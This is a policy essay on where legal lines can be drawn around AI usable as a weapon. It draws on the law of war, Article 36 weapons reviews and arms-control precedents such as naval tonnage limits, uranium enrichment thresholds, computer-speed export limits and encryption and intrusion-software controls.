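# Regulating AI That Can Be Used as a Weapon: Where the Line Can Be Drawn, and Why Compute and Size Are Weak Tests

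## What counts as a weapon, and four AI systems that test the answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) can serve as a weapon in two ways. Armies and arms makers build some AI systems for fighting, such as the software that guides an attack drone. Companies and universities build far more systems for ordinary work, but people can use some of these to do serious damage. For example, a bank's engineers might use a language model to find a flaw in the bank's software and patch it, while a thief might ask the same model the same question, get the same answer and use it to break in.

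A law or treaty that restricts weapons without restricting the engineers therefore needs some property that distinguishes the cases. Legislators, diplomats and researchers have proposed the amount of computation used to train a model, its size, the dangerous things it can do in tests, its role in decisions to use force, its purpose, and who has access to it. All of these proposals depend on some idea of what a weapon is. The word has its longest history in the law of war, where it is used more loosely than one might expect.

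### How the law of war uses the word

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in armed conflict, has no general definition of "weapon". Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, refers to weapons, means and methods of warfare but defines none of them. Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, examined the negotiating record and found that the delegates had not tried to define these terms.

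Lawyers work instead from the word "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), a widely accepted reading is that a weapon is an instrument that can carry out attacks. Violence here means killing or injuring people, or capturing, destroying or neutralising objects. Some states, including France, Germany and Japan, also count certain harms inside computers, such as disabling a network or deleting data, so for them software can be a weapon.

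A weapon system is a weapon together with the parts that are integral to its working. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor that a state buys as part of a missile, which lawyers must consider along with the missile. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from detecting an incoming rocket to firing at it. Buchan uses "means of warfare" more widely, to include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Biller and Schmitt use the term only for weapons and weapon systems. The difference matters because the United States reviews the legality of weapons and weapon systems but not of other means. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing. It need not involve a weapon; starving a population, for example, is a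 forbidden method.

Military manuals and expert groups have written their own definitions of "weapon". Biller and Schmitt collect many of them, and *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), adds others. The definitions below date from between 2003 and 2018. They look similar but differ in which property makes something a weapon.

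| Whose wording | Deciding words | What makes a thing a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | "designed to" kill, injure, disable or destroy | design |
| Australia's review guide | "designed or intended to be used in warfare" to cause harm | design or intention |
| Norway's defence ministry | "particularly suited for use in combat" | fitness for fighting |
| Expert manual on air and missile warfare | in combat use and "capable of causing" injury or damage | use plus capability |
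| *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert manual on cyber operations | "used, designed, or intended to be used" to cause harm | any one of use, design or intention |

Biller and Schmitt hold that an object is a weapon in the legal sense only if it was designed to do harm. A rock that a soldier picks up to strike an enemy is not a weapon, but a small club carved for hitting people is. Likewise, an ordinary truck does not become a weapon system when fighters bolt a rocket launcher to it. Biller and Schmitt argue that without the design requirement, the category would grow so broad that its rules could no longer be applied meaningfully. That concern is fair for objects like rocks, but the requirement is less reassuring for a technology whose most capable products have no single design purpose.

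They also conclude that computer code can be part of a method of warfare but never a weapon, a view most specialists reject. Every accepted weapon they examine, from clubs to nerve agents, harms its target with no further mechanism in between, and they argue that code does not. The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which Schmitt himself edited, had all classed malware as a weapon. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, calls the definition of "cyber weapon" unsettled but says that, at a minimum, a tool that can carry out attacks in the legal sense should count.

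### The duty to review new weapons

Classifying a system as a weapon triggers legal duties, the most general of which is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international rule that binds that state. The duty begins at the research stage. A state that buys a weapon must make its own assessment and may not rely on the seller's. "New" means new to the state concerned, so it covers an old design bought for the first time and a familiar weapon after a change that alters what it does. Buchan's example is defensive software that a state modifies so that it pursues intruders into their own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a new review.

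The Lieber Institute article *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, holds that a state should legally review software it acquires for use in conflict, even if the software was first written for other purposes. So an army that buys a commercial language model to attack enemy networks should review it, whatever its makers intended.

However, reviewers consider only the weapon's normal or expected use. According to Lawand's guide, a state need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. This limit is sensible when the buyer is an army with a doctrine and a chain of command. But with general-purpose AI, regulators mostly fear misuse by somebody else, which Article 36 does not cover.

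Article 36 also binds only states, so it affects a private firm selling on the open market only where a state examines the product, for instance before granting an export licence. According to the Lieber Institute article, cyber tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict fall outside weapons review, which excludes most espionage and all ordinary crime. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, yet Buchan repeats a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but do conduct them. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it, and Israel seems to take a similar position.

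### Dual-use and weapon-capable

In export law, a dual-use item is one that has both civilian and military uses, and governments control the export of listed items for that reason. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief, takes this meaning from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on the export of arms and sensitive technology. The brief also shows that the term's meaning varies. A US policy on pathogen research applies "dual use" to work that could harm public health, crops or the environment, even if the work has no military use. In October 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, applied the term to general-purpose AI models that might help someone build biological weapons or exploit software flaws. The European Union's AI Act covers some of the same risks but does not use the term for models.

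The label "dual-use" is both too broad and too narrow for drawing a line around dangerous AI. In its everyday sense, it covers translation models, route planners and spreadsheets, because an army can use them, but none of these is much of a threat. It can also exclude a network trained only to recognise tanks from the air, which may have no civilian use. Regulators are concerned with AI systems that could contribute directly to a serious attack or to mass harm, whether or not anyone built them for that, and "weapon-capable systems" is a better name for this group. It includes the tank-recognition network and a commercial model that can break into computers, but not the translation model, though that may well save an army time.

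### The parts of a model

Several of the proposed dividing lines refer to technical quantities, so a few terms need defining. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers the network multiplies by are its parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples.

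Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Running the trained model on new inputs is called inference. Each use requires more computation, which the training compute figure doesn't include.

The finished parameters, called the model's weights, are stored in a file. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its developer and can alter it by further training. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with ten million parameters takes up 20 megabytes, about the size of a handful of photographs. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive, though running it at a useful speed requires far more equipment than storing it. An open-weight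 model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer cannot recall the downloaded copies, and rules that depend on the developer monitoring its customers do not work for those copies.

### Four test cases

A criterion that sounds reasonable in general can fail the first time it is applied to a real system, so this section compares the criteria using four systems chosen to differ in size, purpose and closeness to the actual harm.

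The drone network is a small vision model on board an attack drone. A human operator picks out a vehicle on a screen, and the network tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists several fielded drones with AI features, including Russia's Lancet, which reportedly can also find targets by itself.

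The targeting software recommends people or buildings as targets to officers, who make the final decision. Buchan describes two such Israeli systems from the war that began in 2023. Lavender marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies structures. Human analysts check the suggestions before senior officers decide.

The language model is a general-purpose system that writes, translates and programs for millions of customers. It can also find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, an ability that defenders want as much as intruders do.

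The design model proposes proteins or other molecules with properties that its user specifies. A drug company might ask for a molecule that binds to only one receptor, but someone else could ask for a poison. The model outputs only a sequence or a formula, so a person with a laboratory still has to make the substance.

Existing law covers the two military systems fairly well. The drone is a weapon on every definition in the table, and its network is an integral part of the weapon system. But the drone is not necessarily an *autonomous* weapon. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reserves that term for systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, and locking on to a target someone has already defined is not enough. The ICRC's definition does not require AI, and a landmine meets it. The targeting software's status is less certain.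 The ICRC paper does not address such tools, while Buchan counts Lavender and Gospel as means of warfare because they feed directly into attacks, a dispute about the system's role in the use of force.

The law of war barely applies to the language model and the design model, neither of which is designed as a weapon. An army that adopted one for attacks would have to review it, but a criminal gang or a lone poisoner would not, and neither would the company whose model they used. A definition based on capability would cover both models, but also a great deal of harmless software and most of the chemicals and equipment in a chemistry department.

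### Is "AI weapon" too vague to ban?

Some writers on AI policy conclude from cases like these that a ban on "AI weapons", modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention, is implausible because nobody can say exactly what the phrase covers. The negotiations give them some support. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name disagreement over definitions as one of the main barriers to regulating even conventional autonomous weapons. The definition that the United States submitted to the United Nations covers systems that identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator, and critics say this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition is too narrow, because it covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention, which excludes most of what armies have deployed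 or soon will.

The reply is that civilian and weapons work overlap in biology too. Laboratories grow dangerous pathogens to make vaccines, yet states still outlawed biological weapons by testing for purpose instead of listing every organism (the chemical weapons treaty has a similar rule, the general-purpose criterion). AI designed to find and destroy targets is a clear case of a weapon, and on this view it is no harder to separate from related civilian AI than a germ weapon is from a vaccine. Few people now think of general-purpose AI as weapons technology, but that could change, since its developers describe it as immensely powerful and military agencies take a close interest in it.

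The reply succeeds for the drone network. A category can be useful even if its edge is vague, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues show how to draw a tighter boundary for military systems. They ask whether the system depends on machine learning that brings its own risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and whether that component helps to decide or advise on lethal force, with or without human oversight. The targeting software meets both tests, as does a drone that picks its own targets.

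It is much weaker for the language model. A state that wants a biological weapon has to produce the agent in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to deliver it, and a treaty can forbid those steps without forbidding vaccine laboratories. With the language model there may be no such steps. A defender and an intruder can use the same file on the same computer, and only their requests differ. The design model falls between the two, since its user must still do the laboratory work. For some systems, then, the vagueness of the phrase matters less than how little separates lawful from unlawful use, which better drafting will not change.

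### What a dividing line has to do

A usable line has to meet five demands.

1. It should track danger: systems above the line should be more able to contribute to serious harm than systems below it.
2. Someone should be able to check it before the harm occurs. A test that only a court can apply afterwards may punish, but it comes too late to prevent.
3. It should be hard to evade, so that a developer cannot escape by splitting, renaming or slightly altering a system that stays just as dangerous.
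4. It should last. A number that fits this year's models and needs rewriting next year is a poor basis for a treaty that takes a decade to negotiate.
5. It should spare civilian use.

Tests for what counts as a weapon involve a trade-off between relevance and ease of checking. Purpose is close to the central concern, and a test based on it spares honest users, but an inspector cannot determine purpose from a file of weights. A parameter count is easy to check but does not show what anyone intends. Reviews under Article 36 involve a similar trade-off because they consider only normal or expected use, which keeps the task manageable but leaves out misuse.

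How well a line must perform also depends on what happens to a system that crosses it. Suppose a rule catches 1,000 systems and ten of them are dangerous. If the rule is a ban, society loses 990 useful products to stop ten bad ones. If it is a licence, 990 developers wait and pay, and most then carry on. If it is a duty to report, they fill in a form. Widening a rule to take in another class of systems is worth it, roughly, when

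p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of dangerous systems in the class, H the harm that the rule would prevent for each of those, and C the burden on each harmless one. In the example p is one in a hundred, so H must exceed 99 times C. A reporting duty keeps C small, and a crude line may be good enough for it. It also keeps H small, since a report by itself stops nobody; its value lies in what officials do next.

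Legal review can also tolerate a broad definition because it seldom has to end in a yes or a no. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough terrain and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions under which they may use it. A ban doesn't allow this kind of conditional approval, and its mistakes do more harm in both directions. A system that falls just outside the wording remains lawful under that ban however dangerous it is, whereas Lawand's guide tells officials who are unsure whether a device is a weapon to take the question to the review authority.

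## How earlier arms control separated weapons from civilian goods

States have separated weapons from civilian goods for more than a century, mostly by one of two methods. Some agreements limit a measurable quantity, such as a ship's weight or a missile's range. Others forbid an item only when somebody makes or keeps it for a hostile purpose. Both methods worked less well when governments later applied them to computers and software.

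### Limits set by a number

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships by weight. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and each navy had a total allowance for battleships: 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Weight was a good guide to danger because guns, armour and engines are heavy, so a designer could add to one only by cutting another or building a heavier ship. In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control across 24 military technologies, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that warships were easy to recognise. Their large guns and heavy armour set them apart from merchant ships, so intelligence services could judge what a foreign shipyard was building even though the treaty provided for no inspections.

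Navies responded to the treaty by building ships that it did not limit in number. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and navies raced to build cruisers of that size. It defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed that gap and set separate limits for cruisers with larger and smaller guns. Japan then built its *Mogami* class with the smaller guns and replaced those guns with larger ones after the treaties lapsed.

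The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 informal agreement among supplier states, sets its strictest export rules for rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The weight is roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance is about what would matter in a war between neighbours. Neither threshold depends on what a missile actually carries. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain that states were worried about the payload, but outsiders can observe a missile's gross physical features much more easily, so several agreements restrict whole classes of missile, including some conventional ones.

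The Missile Technology Control Regime applies its strictest controls to missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and sellers design missiles to fall just below that threshold. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. India and Russia gave the range of their BrahMos cruise missile as 290 kilometres until India joined the regime in 2016, and then extended it. Many missiles can fly further with a lighter warhead, so officials have to consider how far a missile could fly with a different payload. Because chemical and biological warheads can weigh much less than 500 kilograms, the members added a test of purpose in 1993. They would presume against exporting any missile they judged was meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction, whatever its range or payload.

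The line for highly enriched uranium has the firmest basis. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%. At around 93%, a bare sphere of about 50 kilograms is enough for an explosive chain reaction, but at 20% it takes several hundred kilograms. Below 20%, a bomb soon becomes too heavy to be practical.

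Enrichment effort follows a formula. Engineers measure it in separative work units, and producing P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, with W kilograms of waste, takes

P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and each x is the share of uranium-235 in the product, waste or feed. If the waste contains 0.3%, one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units of work, starting from natural uranium. Roughly 128 of those units go into reaching 4%, and 174 into reaching 20%. So a country with a stockpile just under the line has already done nine-tenths of the work.

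The obvious way around the limit is to enrich uranium to just below it. Iran began enriching to just under 20% in 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor. But crossing the line doesn't by itself break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. As Vaynman and Volpe explain, the treaty bans weapons but lets states produce fissile material if they accept inspection. Inspectors and guards mainly use the 20% line to decide where to concentrate, so an error on either side of it does less harm than it would under a ban.

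### Tests of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 relies on purpose, because factories use toxic chemicals by the thousand tonnes and a numerical limit would not work. Under its general-purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. The clause about types and quantities gives outsiders something to check, since a laboratory can explain a few grams of a nerve agent as material for testing gas masks, but not a tank of it.

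The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look. Schedule 1 covers substances with hardly any use except as weapons, such as sarin, and each state may have no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which plastics manufacturers use in bulk, and factories that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare their output. The schedules do not define chemical weapons. Chlorine is on none of them, since waterworks everywhere need it, but an army that drops barrels of it on a town has used a chemical weapon.

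An earlier rule that defined the weapon by its delivery device shows why the drafters avoided a narrower definition. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles. It therefore technically allowed Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, which used canisters.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test. It forbids biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities with no protective or other peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. But it has no schedules and no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty's wording was adequate and the programme plainly broke it, but nobody had the right to inspect the sites.

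Lamberth and Scharre cite a smaller example that has worked so far, a 1995 protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It sets no limit on a laser's power, so it has not needed revision as lasers improved, and armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Tests based on purpose seem to last longer than numerical limits, but they work only if someone can find out the purpose. That was easier for a tank of nerve agent than for a fermenter that could also brew vaccine.

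### Computer speed

The United States began restricting computer exports when supercomputers were rare and American companies made nearly all of them. Officials wanted to keep them from foreign weapons laboratories and set the limit in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe how the limit changed in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress. In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. By 1994, the limit was 1,500. In 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers, with its closest allies in the first. The third tier included China, Russia, India and Israel, and the limit for civilian buyers there rose as follows.

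| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The dates from 1999 on are announcement dates, and some changes took effect months later. Over six years the limit grew 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004 ordinary new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule.

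These increases followed the computer market. The US Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the August 2000 limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 processors. The law required the president to consider every military use that a higher limit would allow. GAO counted 172 known military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and found that the president's report discussed only 22 of them and did not assess how any would affect national security.

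Buyers could also get around the limit by linking many small computers. Clusters of off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 1999, two and a half times the limit set the following year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, concluded in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". However, officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. The MTOPS rating was a poor measure even for single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and did not account for how fast a computer could fetch data from memory. A 1997 expert group found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

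Even a perfect measure of a computer's speed would have been an unreliable guide to its danger. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. Simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests as well as a fast computer. A faster machine could help a country that already had the data replace some tests and hide its progress, but it would have done little for most other countries.

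The government also tried sorting buyers by purpose. From 1996 to 2000, military customers in third-tier countries needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, well below the civilian limit. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 still obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the rules, and Russia moved them to a civilian computing centre only after two years of negotiation. China allowed no checks on delivered machines until 1998, and many state-owned Chinese companies had close ties to the army, so a civilian order gave little assurance that the military would not use the computer.

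Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. That may be right, since nobody measured how much the controls slowed any weapons programme. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which count trillions of calculations per second and adjust for the type of processor. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again failed to give Congress the full analysis that the law required. Limits still had to be raised under the new unit, as in 2017, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement raised one of their computer limits from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops.

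### Encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Its early users were mostly soldiers and spies, and the United States classed nearly all of it as a munition, under the same law as guns and missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 report *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally allowed the export of commercial products with keys of up to 40 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1).

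Key length measured fairly directly how hard the encryption was to break. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a government agency could search. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. The rule let through encryption that US intelligence could break and held back the rest.

But honest customers also needed strong encryption. A bank that sends payments abroad has to keep out the same skilled intruders as a foreign ministry does. Officials made exceptions for banks, then for the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, insurers, health firms and, with some restrictions, online merchants. In October 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. The department allowed 56-bit keys if the maker promised to develop a system that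 would let the authorities recover them. The government dropped that condition in 1998. Rules issued in January 2000 allowed keys of any length, after a technical review, to most customers outside seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

Power stations run on uranium enriched to 5%, and a bomb needs far more, so a 20% limit hardly affects electricity generation. Similarly, merchant ships had no use for 16-inch guns. Encryption had no comparable gap between civilian and military needs, because any key long enough to keep out criminals abroad also kept out American spies. I would not expect a numerical limit to work under those conditions, however carefully officials chose it.

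Controls on encryption also raised a free speech problem that controls on ships and uranium did not. The munitions rules treated the disclosure of encryption software or technical data to a foreigner as an export, so a researcher who described new work at a conference in the United States could in principle need a licence. Several researchers sued on free speech grounds. Courts ruled differently depending on whether they saw source code mainly as expression or as a working device. In May 1999, a federal appeals court struck down the Commerce Department's rules as an unconstitutional prior restraint.

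### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to control surveillance technology without a numerical threshold, using rules proposed by France and the United Kingdom. *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018), an article from the law firm Covington, gives the rules' main definition. Intrusion software meant software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections and then perform certain actions, such as extracting data. The controls covered systems that generate, deliver or communicate with such software, as well as technology for developing it.

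According to Just Security, a legal policy website, people involved in the negotiations said they wanted to curb the trade in large commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that security researchers use. The wording they agreed on was broader. When the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule in 2015 to carry out the agreement, security companies and researchers objected in large numbers. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that the rule on development technology would have covered exploits written to prove that a flaw was real, and programs that generate exploits automatically. A researcher in Texas who wanted to warn a German software company about a flaw in its product might have had to apply for a licence first, a requirement that criminals looking for the same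 flaw would have ignored.

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 to renegotiate. The amendment came in December 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new notes to the technology control and definitions of "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change and quoted Katie Moussouris, a specialist who had worked on it, as saying that sharing across borders for these purposes no longer needed a licence. The United States issued its own version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), eight years after the original agreement.

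The drafters first tried to describe the software they wanted to control, but attackers' and defenders' tools fit the same description. They fixed this by exempting certain activities, whatever code was involved. This is the closest precedent for the language model among the four test cases, since a model that finds flaws and writes exploits is very nearly the automatic generator that worried researchers in 2015.

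### Why some agreements succeed

Vaynman and Volpe offer a general explanation for these results. They argue that almost every military technology has related civilian uses, so knowing that a technology is dual-use doesn't help a negotiator much. Its distinguishability and integration matter more. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, given what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely armies and the economy use it.

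If military and civilian uses of a technology look alike, a state needs more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors will also see things they weren't sent to check, such as other weapons and trade secrets, so states refuse to let them in. States can often cope with either problem alone, but the two together create what the study calls a "dead zone", where inspections are necessary but unacceptable.

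| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with no inspections or limited ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements on a narrow range of activities, often with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

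The best evidence comes from weapons that became easier or harder to separate from civilian goods over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known surface sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached agreement.

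Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart by purpose. Early ones had narrow tasks, and US intelligence could distinguish them well enough for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to do without verification. In the 1970s spacecraft began to dock with each other, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments signed a treaty on missiles in June 1979, during the first round, so bad relations can't easily explain why the satellite talks failed.

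I find this comparison more convincing than the overall tally. Five technologies fall in the dead zone, and only one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, covers any of them. The study counts that treaty as support for the theory because it was so hard to verify. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The study's 24 technologies also exclude anything that only improves other weapons, such as microprocessors. AI would mostly be excluded too, so the study's forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the cases used to test it.

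Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, with any differences hidden in the software, and that armies and companies will both use AI so widely that no state will want a rival's inspectors to examine it. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, although states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their argument concerns rival states that cannot compel each other, whereas a government can order a company on its own territory to open its files. Fear of disclosure is therefore a much smaller obstacle for domestic law, though military and civilian AI may be just as hard to tell apart.

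### What might make AI arms control feasible

Lamberth and Scharre are somewhat more hopeful. They distinguish whether states want to restrict a weapon from whether they can. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but states have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. For the same reason, limits on AI are less likely as long as generals expect it to decide wars.

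Whether a restriction can work depends on how clear the rule is, whether parties can obey it and check that others do, and how few parties are needed to make it work. Clear, complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Accidents can also undo a rule. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Then, in August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

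AI does poorly on most of these points. A ban on "AI" would be about as vague as a ban on "industrialization" in the nineteenth century, and a great many states and companies would have to agree to it. Verifying compliance is the hardest part. Two drones can look identical even if only one chooses its own targets. Inspectors could examine the software, but the owner could install a different version as soon as they left, in far less time than it takes to build another enrichment plant. Devices that report every change would help, but an ordinary update on the eve of a war might then look like a violation. Engineers could instead build the permitted program permanently into a chip.

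The more promising ideas do not require inspecting software. If states feared swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not, much as earlier agreements restricted classes of missile regardless of warhead. Or they could regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another vessel. Lamberth and Scharre point out that rules on visible behaviour would not work for AI inside a nuclear command system, which no adversary can watch. Such rules would not work for targeting software at a headquarters either. Lamberth and Scharre disagree with Vaynman and Volpe about AI as a whole, but both pairs expect least from rules that depend on inspecting code.

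### Does the comparison with uranium hold?

People who want to control AI often take nuclear inspections as their model. Those inspections owe much of their success to uranium being a physical substance. Its danger level can be measured, enriching it takes large plants, and inspectors have kept account of it for decades. An inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, whereas copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods, and the encryption and intrusion-software episodes fit that record.

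The difference between software and physical materials is greater when the software is published. The Centre for Future Generations notes that both the Wassenaar rules and the European Union's export regulation exempt software that is generally available to the public. Enriched uranium has no such exemption, and nobody could use one, because uranium can't be published. A developer who posts a program for anyone to download may take it outside these rules altogether.

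Uranium also does not improve over time, because physics fixes the mass that an explosive chain reaction requires at a given enrichment and density. Better designs have reduced the amount of uranium in a bomb since 1945, but they have not made uranium well below 20% enrichment practical for weapons, so the 20% line is still a useful guide to danger. Software, by contrast, gets more efficient. Lamberth and Scharre cite research that the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, the requirement falls about 4,000-fold in nine years. A fixed limit on computation would therefore let through steadily better systems, whereas the limits on computer speed caught steadily more ordinary machines.

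Enrichment technology has also improved. Modern centrifuges use around a fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion plants needed for the same separative work. This made highly enriched uranium easier to produce, but it didn't make the 20% line wrong, because the line applies to the uranium and not to the effort of making it. If negotiators had limited a plant's electricity use instead, the centrifuge would have made the limit useless. Training compute is closer to electricity use than to enrichment level, because it measures what went into a system rather than what came out.

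Earlier arms control methods apply best to AI that is attached to something physical. States could limit an attack drone's weight, range and warhead without examining its neural network. The Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids making a poison for hostile use, whether a chemist or an AI model proposed the molecule, though it does not regulate the model itself. A language model has no physical feature to limit, and civilian and military needs for it do not differ enough to mark a boundary. Its nearest precedents are two software controls that governments had to rewrite.

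Chips are easier to control than the rest of AI because they are physical, only a few countries can make the most advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on chips could be useful even if some are smuggled, because a smuggler would need a great many to train such a model. They also warn that running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so the controls become much less effective once somebody publishes or steals the model's weights.

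## Training compute and model size as dividing lines

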